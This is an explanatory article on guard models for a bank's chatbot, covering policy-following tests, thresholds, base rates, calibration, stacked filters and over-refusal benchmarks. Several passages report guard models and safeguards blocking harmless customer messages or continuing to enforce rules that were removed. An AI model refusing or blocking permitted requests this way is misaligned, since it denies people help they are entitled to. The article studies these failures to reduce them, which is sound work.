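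The team also made a version of the whole DynaBench test in which it deleted the rules that had been broken in 30% of the violations and shuffled the rules in half of all the examples. The smaller DynaGuard-4B's accuracy fell from 72% to 59%. Its accuracy and F1 scores imply that its false positive rate rose from about 23% (64 of 276 permitted conversations) to about 44% (158 of 356), while its recall stayed at about 67%. If a company relaxed a rule, this model would still block many of the newly permitted replies.

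### Reordering and rewording the rules

As a control, the team gave models the same rules in different orders, using 2,000 examples from another dataset, GuardSet-X. In each example, one rule decides the label.

| Model | Accuracy in the original order | Average accuracy after reordering | Consistency of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 72.8% | 80% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89% |
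| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.7% | 67.1% | 66% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 74.2% | 87% |

DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell 7.4 points after reordering, enough to put it behind the reasoning version of Qwen. The drop is unlikely to be chance, since the smaller DynaGuard's accuracy varied by only about a point between repeated runs. DynaGuard-8B changed fewer verdicts than the ordinary Qwen model, but more of its changes were for the worse. GuardReasoner, a guard model that writes out its reasoning, became more accurate after reordering, so the original order had apparently been causing some of its errors.

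Rewording a policy can have a similar effect. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) reports a test of five general-purpose models that judged records of AI agents' actions against a written safety policy. Three annotators confirmed that the reworded policies kept their meaning. The researchers also ran identical prompts several times to measure how often verdicts changed by chance. GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts changed 6.8% of the time.

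Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts in all five models, and all but one of the 516 changes went from unsafe to safe, as they should. But some edits that didn't alter the policy's meaning also changed verdicts. Moving the exceptions from the middle of the rules to a separate section at the front changed 6% to 9% of verdicts, beyond the chance rate, in three of the four smaller models. The larger GPT-5.6-sol showed no such effect.

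Weng and colleagues also added version numbers and review committee notes to the policy. Between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts then changed, mostly from safe to unsafe, though some would have changed by chance. Company policies are full of such material, so the bank should probably remove it before giving its policy to a guard model.

### Making the model name the rule

The LPG team's own guard model, Latent Policy Guardrail, has four billion parameters and uses two remedies for these faults. First, its verdict must include the number of the broken rule, as in "unsafe, policy 3", so recognizing that a reply looks bad is not enough to match the training answer. The number also shows the bank's staff which rule caused a wrong block, so they can rewrite that rule.

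The second remedy is to vary the list of rules from one training example to the next. For each example, the software draws between four and ten rules, including any that the example breaks, and shuffles them. It sometimes adds a rule or two from an unrelated source. Because the lists vary across about 40,000 examples, the model can't do well by memorising a list or the position of a rule.

LPG also reasons without generating text. It passes its internal state through ten extra steps before giving a verdict, which takes about 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 8.4 seconds for the reasoning version of Qwen.

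| Model | GuardSet-X accuracy | Changed DynaBench accuracy | Changed DynaBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 77.3% | 65.0% | 55.1% |
| DynaGuard-4B | 81.0% | 59.5% | 53.2% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 71.8% | 56.6% |
| LPG-4B | 96.9% | 72.2% | 58.8% |

LPG trained on 7,491 other examples from GuardSet-X and DynaGuard didn't, which makes LPG's 15-point lead on that dataset less impressive. On the changed DynaBench test, LPG beat DynaGuard-8B by 0.4 points, or about two conversations out of 543. The better evidence for LPG is that its accuracy fell by less than two points between the original and changed tests, while DynaGuard-4B, a model of the same size, lost 12 points.

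The team didn't run LPG on the separate rule-removal test, so LPG has no score to compare with DynaGuard's 36%. It also didn't train versions without rule numbers or without varied lists, which would have shown whether either remedy works. A version without the ten internal steps scored 68% on the changed test, so those steps account for about four points.

The software always includes the broken rule when it draws a list of rules, so LPG's training has few if any examples of messages that were prohibited until their rule was removed.

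### Guard models that remember their old policy

Other guard models besides DynaGuard have this problem. Liu and colleagues tested five, comparing each with the general-purpose model it was built from. They used one policy much like those in the guard models' training and one that was new to the guard models. The new policy came with FinancialRisk, a test of 2,333 messages in eight categories, including impartiality, misconduct and the disclosure of confidential information. Every model received the relevant policy in its prompt. The table gives F1 scores.

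| Guard model | Familiar policy: guard model | Familiar policy: original model | Finance policy: guard model | Finance policy: original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

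On the finance policy, four of the five guard models did worse than the models they came from, apparently because safety training had made them less able to follow new instructions. Granite Guardian did only slightly worse. The exception was the smallest Llama Guard, which did slightly better than the very weak model it came from.

Most of the errors here were missed violations. Llama Guard 3 8B caught 55% of the violations under the finance policy, while the model it was fine-tuned from caught 83% with about the same precision. After the rule deletions, DynaGuard instead flagged content that its policy no longer prohibited. In both cases the model seems to have kept enforcing something like its old policy, which produces missed violations when a company adds rules and false positives when it removes them.

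### Training on altered policies

Liu and colleagues' remedy, *Augmented Policy Training*, adds one altered copy of each training example. They started with 24,096 user messages and a 12-category policy, which they altered in two ways.

*Category deletion* removes between one and five categories at random and renumbers the rest. In one example, a question about injecting drugs violates category S5. Deleting two other categories renumbers the drugs category to S3, so the correct answer becomes S3. A model that has memorised "drugs means S5" gets the example wrong.

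*Guideline editing* changes the policy so that a permitted message becomes a violation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reads the message and either tightens an existing category or writes a new one. For example, "List of perverse words to call someone" was permitted until Claude added a ban on lists of insults to the harassment category. For a question about whether people may eat any animal, it wrote a new category on the ethical treatment of animals. If a message is so ordinary that no sensible rule would forbid it, the label stays "safe".

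To see what each change contributed, Liu and colleagues trained the same one-billion-parameter Llama model on different versions of the data and tested each trained model on the finance policy.

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original examples | 99% | 55% | 0.71 |
| Original examples, duplicated | 99% | 51% | 0.67 |
| With shuffled categories | 99% | 58% | 0.73 |
| With category deletion | 98% | 64% | 0.77 |
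| With guideline editing | 50% | 100% | 0.67 |
| With deletion and editing | 90% | 78% | 0.83 |

Duplicating the examples didn't help, so the benefit of the full method doesn't come from the extra quantity of data.

The model trained with guideline editing alone caught every violation, but half of its flags were wrong. Liu and colleagues describe it as overly sensitive. The cause may be that every training example with an edited policy is labeled "unsafe", so the model can learn to treat an unfamiliar policy as a sign of a violation. Every policy in the finance test is unfamiliar. Deletion removes this correlation by supplying altered policies with both labels.

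The full method also produced more false positives. The share of wrong flags rose from 1% with ordinary training to 10%, and their number rose from about 4 to about 59, of which 43 were for supposed breaches of impartiality in financial services. A bank would have to decide whether the much higher recall is worth the extra false positives.

On the finance policy, the small model detected violations with an F1 of 0.83, tying Granite Guardian 8B and beating Llama Guard 3 8B and ShieldGemma 9B. The small model often detected a violation without identifying which rule applied. Its F1 for naming the violated category was 0.39, compared with 0.53 for Llama Guard 3 8B and 0.62 for ShieldGemma 9B.

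Two other details weaken the result. Liu and colleagues used 800 further FinancialRisk messages to check the model during development, so the finance policy, though new to the model, had probably influenced their choices. When they repeated the experiment with a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, F1 on the finance policy was 0.81 before any training, 0.75 after ordinary training and 0.80 after the full method. The full method therefore recovered most of the loss from ordinary training but did not improve on the untrained model.

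Augmented Policy Training includes no examples of the case in which DynaGuard failed, where a policy change makes a violating message permissible. Guideline editing only makes policies stricter, and category deletion always leaves at least one category that the message violates. Liu and colleagues explain that relaxing a policy is harder to automate because a message may break several rules, each of which would need a careful rewrite. That is a good reason not to loosen definitions automatically, but a weaker reason to avoid deleting every category that a message violates, which the LPG team did in its test. Such deletion does require complete labels, because if an annotator missed one of the broken rules, the example would be labelled as permitted while still violating the policy.

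*SingGuard* (2026) edits the policy, relabels examples under the new wording, and trains on those that change from unsafe to safe as well as those that change from safe to unsafe.

### Opposite labels for the same content

Chakrabarti and colleagues trained CoPE with *Contradictory Example Training*, which shows the model the same post under several policies that disagree about it. For example, one version of a bank's policy might forbid any mention of an investment product, while another might forbid only direct instructions to buy. "Our bond fund charges 0.4% a year" violates the first version but is permitted under the second, so a model that ignores the policy and always gives the sentence the same label will get one of the two examples wrong.

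The team wrote a moderately strict policy for each of seven subjects, such as hate speech and self-harm, and then four variations on each, from very permissive to very strict. For some subjects, it also made three to five smaller variations of each policy by removing a single element, such as one of the groups that a hate-speech rule protects. The rest of the wording stayed identical, so the model had to detect the one difference. Each of these subjects had roughly 15 to 25 policies, all applied to the same posts.

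The range of policies, from permissive to strict, probably matters. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) found that training an image classifier on one extreme policy sharply lowered its performance on the others.

The method works only with clear policies. If a rule forbids "offensive content about protected groups", a model can guess most labels from a general sense of what people find offensive, so it doesn't learn to read the policy. Chakrabarti and colleagues therefore insisted on unambiguous policies and developed Binocular Labeling to help write them. A policy doesn't have to be sensible to be useful for training, as long as everyone can apply it the same way.

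They then tested CoPE on posts and policy variations that they had kept out of training.

| Subject | CoPE precision | CoPE recall | GPT-4o precision | GPT-4o recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 89% | 93% | 97% | 78% |
| Hate speech, public Ethos test | 80% | 88% | 91% | 78% |
| Toxic speech | 93% | 87% | 64% | 89% |
| Sexual content | 96% | 83% | 95% | 72% |
| Self-harm | 83% | 93% | 84% | 93% |
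| Harassment | 69% | 78% | 100% | 17% |

CoPE has nine billion parameters and equals or beats GPT-4o's F1 on every row, though GPT-4o is now an old model. Its weak subject is harassment, where 31% of its flags were wrong. Chakrabarti and colleagues don't know whether the dataset was inconsistent or the subject is inherently difficult. Harassment often depends on who is speaking to whom and what happened before, which a single post may not show. Chakrabarti and colleagues report no scores for the other two subjects, violent threats and drug sales.

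These results show that CoPE is accurate, but they are weaker evidence that it follows the policy text. Suppose two versions of a policy give the same verdict on 90% of posts. A model that has memorised the first version and ignores its prompt will still be right about 90% of posts under the second. To rule this out, the team would have to report how often CoPE's verdict changes on the posts where the two versions differ. The team also didn't train a comparison model without the contradictions, so their effect is unknown.

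CoPE's successor, CoPE-B-A4B, came out in 2026 with open weights. It accepts long policies, and it is fast because it uses only about four billion of its 25 billion parameters for any given piece of content. ROOST gave no accuracy figures when it announced the release. It said that developers lack reliable benchmarks for comparing safety models, and that the problem is harder for models that take the user's own policy.

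### Giving credit only for both verdicts

*PolicyShiftGuard* tests whether guard models for images change their verdicts when the policy changes. Its benchmark has 265 images and 28 policies, and nearly every image is permitted under some policies and prohibited under others. For example, a medical policy might allow a nude photograph that a family policy blocks. The *Policy Shift Score* uses pairs of cases that have the same image but different policies and different correct verdicts, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it judges both cases correctly. A model that always gives the same verdict on an image scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores about 25%.

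GuardReasoner-VL-3B, an existing image guard model, had an average F1 of 59% but a Policy Shift Score of only 3%. This is far below random guessing, because the model almost never changed its verdict on an image when the policy changed. On the same measure, Llama Guard 4 scored under 2%, GPT-5.4 about 46% and Gemini 3 Flash about 51%.

The seven-billion-parameter PolicyShiftGuard model reached 72%. Its training penalises the model unless it gives the image in each pair a clearly higher violation score under the blocking policy than under the permissive one. Without this penalty, the same data gave an average F1 of 59% instead of 77%. So contradictory examples may work much better when training compares them with each other than when the model sees them one at a time. The model did worse on policies outside its training, with an F1 of 67%, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 74% on them.

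### Are these the changes that companies make?

Most of the tests delete a whole rule or replace one policy with another. Companies do sometimes drop a rule, but they probably make narrower edits more often, like the exception Marta and Jonas added for general facts. CoPE's small variations come closest to such edits, because they change a single element and keep the rest of the text the same. None of the tests uses two successive versions of a real company's policy.

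Adding a rule is another ordinary policy change. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tests this case with a small add-on that uses a classifier's internal signals to predict when its decision will depart from the company's policy. In one dataset, the add-on raised recall on the added rule almost to the classifiers' recall on rules from their training. The bank could use this method only if it had access to its guard model's internal signals, which a hosted service may not provide.

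Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) built *SafePyramid* to test models on policies with more realistic structure. They object that many DynaBench rules, such as "Never use emojis", test general obedience to instructions more than safety. SafePyramid has 1,000 conversations, each with three policies. The first policy has about 16 separate rules. The second adds exceptions that can cancel a rule and conditions that can make a rule stricter, for about 29 rules in all. The third expresses a similar structure in invented terminology, so that a model can't rely on prior knowledge of safety. The table shows how often each model identified exactly the right set of broken rules.

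| Model and method | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented terminology |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54% | 35% | 13% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 39% | 2% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 47% | 42% | 8% |
| DynaGuard-8B, one rule at a time | 7% | 0% | 0.1% |

A conversation counts as correct only if the model gets every rule right, so a model that judged each of 29 rules correctly 97% of the time, independently, would succeed on only about 41% of conversations. The conversations also break between five and seven rules on average, so the benchmark gives little information about how often a guard model blocks a harmless one. Still, the fall from 39% to 2% is large, and it matters for false positives because companies add exceptions to reduce them. For most models, the errors on the second policy came mainly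 from the exceptions. A common mistake was applying an exception because a phrase in the conversation resembled it, even though the rest of the conversation showed that it didn't apply.

Checking one rule at a time, with the related exceptions attached, brought gpt-oss-safeguard back to 42%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that both understanding each rule and combining the rules of a full policy are difficult. For the bank, a separate check for each rule may therefore work better than one long policy, but it would cost more.

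Checking for each kind of violation separately can also increase false positives. Majumdar and colleagues tested Shieldstral on Bluesky's policy by asking it about each post ten times, once for each kind of violation. Shieldstral flagged about a third of the posts. If one "yes" was enough to flag a post and the errors were independent, a wrong "yes" in 4% of the checks would have been enough to produce that rate.

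The bank can run a more relevant test on its own edits. Before it introduces the exception for general facts, it could collect 30 logged replies that the exception should permit and 200 that it shouldn't affect, then run the guard model on all of them with the old and new wording. Flags on the 30 should disappear, and verdicts on the 200 should stay the same. Running the model twice with the old wording would show how many verdicts change by chance.

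## How thresholds and base rates determine the number of errors

A guard model that follows every edit to its policy can still block thousands of customers by mistake. The number depends largely on the threshold and on how rare violations are in the product's traffic.

### Moving the threshold

*OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) calculates a guard model's score from the raw numbers *z* that the model gives to the two words it could write first, "safe" and "unsafe". The score is e^*z*(unsafe) / (e^*z*(safe) + e^*z*(unsafe)), which is always between 0 and 1. CoPE also returns a score from 0 to 1, and ROOST's *Zentropi CoPE* gives the example of a moderation rule that acts only on scores above 0.8.

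The bank's 200 labelled exchanges from the first section show what happens when the threshold moves. (The numbers are still invented.)

| Guard model and threshold | Violations missed, of 40 | Permitted exchanges flagged, of 160 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 0.3 | 4 | 45 |
| Original, 0.5 | 10 | 20 |
| Original, 0.7 | 18 | 8 |
| Retrained with near misses, 0.5 | 6 | 9 |

In the first three rows the scores stay the same, so the bank can only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. Retraining changes the scores. If the index-fund question used to score 0.6 and now scores 0.1, it stops being a false positive, and the bank doesn't have to miss more violations to achieve this. Sharma and colleagues saw this kind of improvement when training on their harmless list raised the share of attacks caught at a fixed false positive rate.

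A company comparing two guard models should hold one error rate fixed and compare the other. Otherwise it can mistake a change in threshold for an improvement in the model.

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues at Apple (2025) measured how steep the trade-off can be. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and averaged its results over nine safety datasets.

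| False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|
| 15.3% (threshold of 0.5) | 76.9% |
| 5% | 46.0% |
| 3% | 32.2% |
| 1% | 13.8% |

Without reasoning, recall at a 1% false positive rate was 40.0%. Reasoning improved accuracy at the ordinary threshold but pushed nearly all the scores towards 0 or 1, including those for messages the model misclassified. In one case, the model gave a harmless message a 9% probability of being unsafe at the start of its reasoning and 99% by the end. No threshold can separate false positives from correct flags when both score 0.99.

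The best threshold also depends on the policy used to label the test data. The guard model Qwen3Guard sorts content into safe, unsafe and controversial, and the user chooses whether controversial content counts as unsafe. In Wang and Li's results, counting it as unsafe lowers the larger model's F1 on the ToxicChat test from 83% to 69%, but raises its F1 on the Aegis test from 76% to 91%.

### One violation in every thousand messages

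Suppose the bank's assistant receives 100,000 messages a month and 100 of them are violations. The bank is choosing between a strict guard model and a lenient one. Their error rates are those that *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured for two real systems on medical questions.

| | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 97.5% | 46% |
| False positive rate | 3.8% | 0.2% |
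| Violations caught, of 100 | about 98 | 46 |
| Permitted messages flagged, of 99,900 | about 3,796 | about 200 |
| Precision | about 2.5% | about 19% |
| Precision if half of all messages were violations | about 96% | above 99% |

The strict model catches nearly all violations, but about 39 of every 40 customers it flags have done nothing wrong. The lenient model misses more than half the violations, and four of every five customers it flags have still done nothing wrong.

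This doesn't show up on a test set that is half violations, because that set has one permitted message for each violation, while the bank's traffic has 999. The false positive rate is the same in both, but it applies to far more permitted messages in the bank's traffic. Even the ranking by F1 reverses, with the strict model scoring 97% and the lenient one 63% on a half-and-half test, but about 5% and about 27% on the bank's traffic. Accuracy is no better a guide, since a filter that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time on that traffic.

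With base rate π, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, the general formula is

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*).

The odds that a flag is correct equal the odds of a violation before the check, here 1 to 999, multiplied by *r*/*f*, the ratio of recall to false positive rate. That ratio is about 26 for the strict model and 230 for the lenient one. For half its flags to be correct at this base rate, a guard model would need a ratio of 999, for example 80% recall with a false positive rate of about 0.08%.

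The same arithmetic applies to any search for something rare. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests how well language models spot false citations in research papers, estimates that at a base rate of 2%, about 24 of every 25 entries flagged by GPT-5.1 would be false alarms. It also says that the ranking of tools on a benchmark carries over to any base rate. This is true of a ranking by precision, because the order depends only on *r*/*f*, but not of a ranking by F1, as the bank's two models show, or by total cost.

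Small test sets make low false positive rates hard to estimate. The lenient model's 0.2% comes from two wrong flags among 1,000 harmless questions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.7%. On the bank's traffic, that would be 24 to 720 wrong flags a month. Even a guard model that made no mistakes on 1,000 permitted messages could have a true rate of 0.3%.

The bank can't easily work out its base rate by counting flags, either. The strict model would flag about 3.9% of messages. If the bank believes the false positive rate is 3.8%, it will infer a base rate of 0.1%, but if the false positive rate is really 3.7%, the actual base rate is twice as high.

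### What each error costs

To choose a threshold, the bank needs to decide how bad each error is. Let C_fp be the cost of a false positive and C_miss the cost of a missed violation, and suppose a message has probability *p* of being a violation. If the bank flags it, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_fp. If the bank lets it through, the expected cost is *p* × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_fp,

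which rearranges to

*p* > C_fp / (C_fp + C_miss).

If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false positive, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. The bank should flag a message even when it is 95% likely to be harmless. A threshold of 50%, which many products use by default, is right only if the two errors cost the same. The bank doesn't need exact costs, since even a cost ratio of 10 gives a threshold of 9%, and a ratio of 50 gives 2%.

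We can use the same ratio to compare the strict and lenient models' weighted error totals for a month, counting each false positive as one unit and each miss as 20.

- With no guard model, 100 misses cost 2,000 units.
- The strict model's 2.5 expected misses cost 50 units and its false positives 3,796, for a total of 3,846.
- The lenient model's 54 misses cost 1,080 units and its false positives 200, for a total of 1,280.

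With these weights, the strict model does more harm than having no guard model at all. It does less harm than the lenient model only if a miss is at least about 70 times as harmful as a false positive. A higher threshold might make the strict model worth using, if its scores are spread out enough to allow one.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) uses a similar calculation to compare language models on seven safety benchmarks. When 5% or less of traffic is harmful, the model that ranks best is OLMo-2-7B, which misses 54% of harmful items but wrongly flags only 10% of harmless ones. The comparison leaves out the option of flagging nothing. If both kinds of error count equally and 5% of messages are harmful, OLMo makes about 12 errors per 100 messages, while flagging nothing results in 5.

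### When a score isn't a probability

The cost rule requires a true probability, and a guard model's score may not be one. A guard model is *calibrated* if its scores match how often violations occur. For example, about 5% of the messages that a calibrated model scores at about 0.05 are violations.

The usual measure of calibration is *expected calibration error*. Researchers sort verdicts into bands by the model's confidence, find the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of verdicts in its band. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, found average calibration errors of 11% to 29% across nine guard models, most often because the models were too confident. Newer models can also be overconfident. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026)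 counts how often a guard model gives a wrong verdict with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate classifiers in the comparison, did so on a substantially larger share of the test examples than LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own model.

A simple repair is *temperature scaling*, which divides the difference between the two raw numbers by a constant so that extreme scores move towards 0.5. Hu fitted one constant to each of six general-purpose models and cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. Scaling keeps the messages in the same order, and Hu notes that it changes no verdicts, though this is true only at a threshold of 0.5. With OLMo's constant of 2.7, a raw score of 0.01 becomes about 0.15, so the 1/21 rule flags a message it would otherwise let through.

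Training on equal numbers of violations and permitted examples also distorts the scores, because the resulting scores suit traffic in which half the messages are violations. If everything else about the training data is realistic, the bank can correct the scores by multiplying the odds by 1/999. A score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, which become 19 to 999, a probability of 1.9%. To reach the 4.8% that the cost rule requires, a message needs a raw score of about 0.98. If the bank set the threshold on the raw score at 0.048, it would flag messages whose true probability of being violations is as low as about one in 20,000.

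Deliberately hard examples make the correction unreliable. Suppose the bank's generator writes messages about bonds in pairs, one violation and one near miss. Half the training messages about bonds are then violations. Among real customers' messages about bonds, the share might be one in 50, because most customers only want to know what a term means or what a fee is. Messages about lost cards are easy to classify and common, and may already have accurate scores near 0. One formula can't correct both groups, so the distortion is worst near the boundary between allowed and prohibited messages, where the bank most needs a good estimate.

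Edge cases are still worth including in the training data because they teach the model to rank messages correctly. The bank can train the model on generated data and then set the threshold using real traffic. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) gives the example of a model that scores every failure at 0.40 and everything else at 0.10. The model separates the two groups perfectly, but a threshold of 0.5 catches none of the failures. Saha recommends choosing the threshold on part of the labelled data and measuring the errors on the rest.

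The bank would have difficulty finding enough violations to label, since 1,000 randomly chosen messages would contain about one. It could label more of the high-scoring messages than the low-scoring ones, then weight the results by how common each score is in real traffic.

Changes to training can also improve calibration. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training Llama Guard models to be robust to changes in wording cut their calibration error by 35% to 40%. Llama Guard 3 8B still had an error of about 23% afterwards, which is far too large to treat its scores as probabilities.

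### False positives add up across filters

Companies often run several filters and block a message if any of them flags it. If five filters each wrongly flag 1% of permitted messages, and their mistakes are independent, together they wrongly flag 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. If they all make the same mistakes, the total stays at 1%. The mistakes of real filters usually overlap in part, which puts the total between these two figures.

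In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured the overlap for seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small chat model from 2023. The safeguards included one guard model, filters for odd-looking text, and an added instruction that encourages refusal. The test used 100 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones and 400 more from OR-Bench, a collection meant to provoke over-refusal. They counted every harmless prompt that went unanswered, whether a safeguard blocked it or the main model declined.

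| | 100 matched prompts | 400 OR-Bench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Main model with no safeguards | 8% | 16% |
| With the guard model only | 26% | 35% |
| Unanswered with at least one safeguard, each tested alone | 60% | 90% |
| Expected if the safeguards' refusals were independent | 81% | 97% |
| All seven running together | 83% | 99% |

Combining the separate tests gives 60%, well below the 81% expected if the mistakes were independent, so the safeguards reject many of the same prompts. Some of that overlap comes from the main model, Vicuna, which declines eight of the prompts by itself. Each safeguard's figure includes those eight, and the independence estimate treats them as seven separate sources of refusals. Counting the eight once and assuming independence only for the rest gives about 68%, so the safeguards' own mistakes overlap less than they appear to in the table.

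When all seven safeguards ran together, even the benefit of that overlap disappeared. The full stack failed to answer 23 prompts that the main model had answered with each safeguard alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to interactions, because two of the safeguards change the main model's input and therefore its behaviour. A company that tests its safeguards one at a time can therefore underestimate how often the finished product refuses.

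These prompts are much harder than ordinary traffic, so a bank can expect to refuse fewer than 83% of its customers. But the results show that a threshold chosen on one kind of harmless message may not give the same refusal rate on another. Alotaibi and Ahmed had calibrated several of the safeguards to block 1% of a separate set of ordinary instructions. One of these safeguards, a classifier that reads the main model's internal signals, raised refusals on the matched prompts from 8% to 26%.

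Errors also accumulate when one filter checks the same answer repeatedly. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) describes a small guard model that checks an answer after each sentence, while the main model is still writing. With a threshold of 0.5, it stopped 95% of harmful answers before they finished, but it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. Longer answers go through more checks, so the guard model has more chances to make a mistake.

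Combining detectors can lower precision even when it raises recall. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a paper on detectors of AI-generated images, an ensemble had 9.4 times the false positive rate of one of the single detectors. At a base rate of 1%, the ensemble's precision would be 13%, compared with 57% for the single detector.

### A cheap filter first, then a slower model

A company can also require two models to flag a message before blocking it. In *two-stage screening*, a fast filter with a low threshold checks every message, and a slower, more thorough model checks only those the filter flags. OpenAI uses this arrangement with its policy-reading models.

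Suppose the bank uses the strict guard model as its first stage. It selects about 3,894 messages for a second model to check, including 98 violations. If the second model catches 90% of those violations and wrongly flags 5% of those permitted messages (both rates are invented), the bank catches about 88 violations and has 190 false positives. Precision rises from 2.5% to about 32%. If a miss costs 20 units, the monthly cost of errors falls to about 435 units, a third of the lenient model's.

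The second model runs on only 3.9% of messages, so it can be slow without adding much to the average delay. Na timed a guard model that answers directly at 68 milliseconds and one that reasons first at about 10 seconds. With those times, the average would be roughly half a second. But nearly all the customers who waited the extra ten seconds would have asked permitted questions.

The second model can't catch violations that the first one missed, so the first model's threshold has to be low. The messages that the first model selects are also harder than average, so the second model will probably make more errors on them than on ordinary traffic. The bank should therefore measure the second model's error rates on messages that the first has selected.

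A slower model doesn't always classify content better. In Na's comparison, the slower reasoning model had a higher F1 than the fast model on users' requests (79% against 76%), but a slightly lower one on the main model's responses.

Another option is to send the second stage the messages that the first model classifies with the lowest confidence. When Na's fast model passed on the least confident half of its cases, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. Hu tested this with general-purpose models, and the results were uneven. Gemma-2-9B's error rate fell from 17.3% to 8.4%, but OLMo-2-7B still got 24.7% of its most confident half wrong. This method can't catch mistakes the first model makes with high confidence, and passing on half of all traffic would give up most of the savings.

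### Warnings, rerouting, review and appeals

So far, we have applied the cost rule as if every flag leads to a block. A false positive does less harm when the action is milder, so a company can set a lower threshold for that action and reserve blocking for stronger cases.

Suppose the bank can add a notice to a doubtful reply, saying that it is general information and linking to a human adviser. An unnecessary notice costs a tenth as much as a wrong block, and a notice on a real violation prevents 60% of the harm. With a miss still costing 20 times as much as a wrong block, comparing the expected costs gives three ranges:

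- Below a probability of about 0.8%, the bank should send the reply unchanged.
- From 0.8% to about 10%, it should add the notice.
- Above 10%, it should block the reply.

The option of showing a notice raises the threshold for blocking from 4.8% to 10%, so fewer customers lose their answer. These ranges work only if the scores are well calibrated, and the 60% is a guess that the bank would have to test.

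The bank could also reroute a flagged question to a more cautious assistant that explains how investments work but never discusses a customer's own situation. A customer flagged by mistake then gets a less specific answer instead of none. The bank would still have to check the second assistant's replies, because they can also break the rule.

Staff time limits human review. At two minutes per flag, reviewing the strict model's flags would take about 130 hours a month, and the lenient model's about eight. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a small model to predict when a moderation model is wrong, and send a case to a person when the predicted chance of error is high enough to justify the cost of a review. In their main setting, a review costs 64% as much as an undetected mistake, so it should be worthwhile only when the chance of error is above 64%.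 However, their cost formula counts the benefit of each caught mistake twice, which lowers the break-even point to 32% and makes review look more worthwhile than it is.

Their system also lets the moderation model answer that it lacks evidence or that the policy doesn't cover the case. Cases with too little evidence go to senior reviewers, while gaps in the policy lead to new wording or more training. This would help the bank identify which messages Marta needs to read and which she and Jonas need to discuss.

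Appeals take less staff time because the bank reads only the cases that customers dispute. But a customer can appeal only if the product notifies her of the block, and many people will close the chat instead of appealing. The number of successful appeals is therefore a minimum count of false positives. To estimate the full number, the bank still has to read a random sample of blocked messages.

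## Benchmark results on where false positives occur

A false positive rate is an average, and the customers who are wrongly blocked aren't a random sample. If the bank's guard model wrongly blocks 1% of permitted messages, the errors could be spread evenly across subjects, or they could include nearly every message from a widow asking what happens to her late husband's shares. Researchers look for such clusters with benchmarks, which are shared sets of labelled examples.

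### Alarming words in harmless senses

Some chatbots used to refuse harmless questions, such as how to kill a process, which means to stop a program. In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest to test for this problem. It has 250 harmless prompts of ten types, all written by hand. Some use a word with two meanings, like "kill". Others ask for the definition of a frightening term, the history of a crime or the private details of a fictional character. Another 200 prompts look similar but are unsafe, so a model can't do well just by answering everything.

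Writing prompts by hand limits the size of a test. For OR-Bench, released in 2024, Justin Cui and colleagues had a language model write harmful requests and then turn them into harmless prompts on the same subjects. A panel of other models removed any that still looked harmful. OR-Bench contains 80,000 prompts, including a harder subset of about 1,000 that several leading models of the time had refused. Both teams built their sets to test chatbots, but developers of guard models have since adopted them.

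*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports XSTest results for ARBITER, a guard model that writes out the best case for calling a prompt safe and the best case for calling it unsafe before it decides. The counts for the two Llama Guard models are calculated from precision and recall figures that Islam et al. took from another paper.

| Guard model | Harmless prompts flagged, of 250 | Unsafe prompts missed, of 200 |
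|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 8 (3.2%) | 40 (20%) |
| Llama Guard 4 | 17 (6.8%) | 45 (22.5%) |
| ARBITER | 12 (4.8%) | 6 (3%) |

Islam and colleagues conclude that ARBITER doesn't tend to over-refuse. That seems fair on this test, though Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged four fewer prompts, a difference that could easily be chance. ARBITER's clear advantage is that it missed far fewer unsafe prompts.

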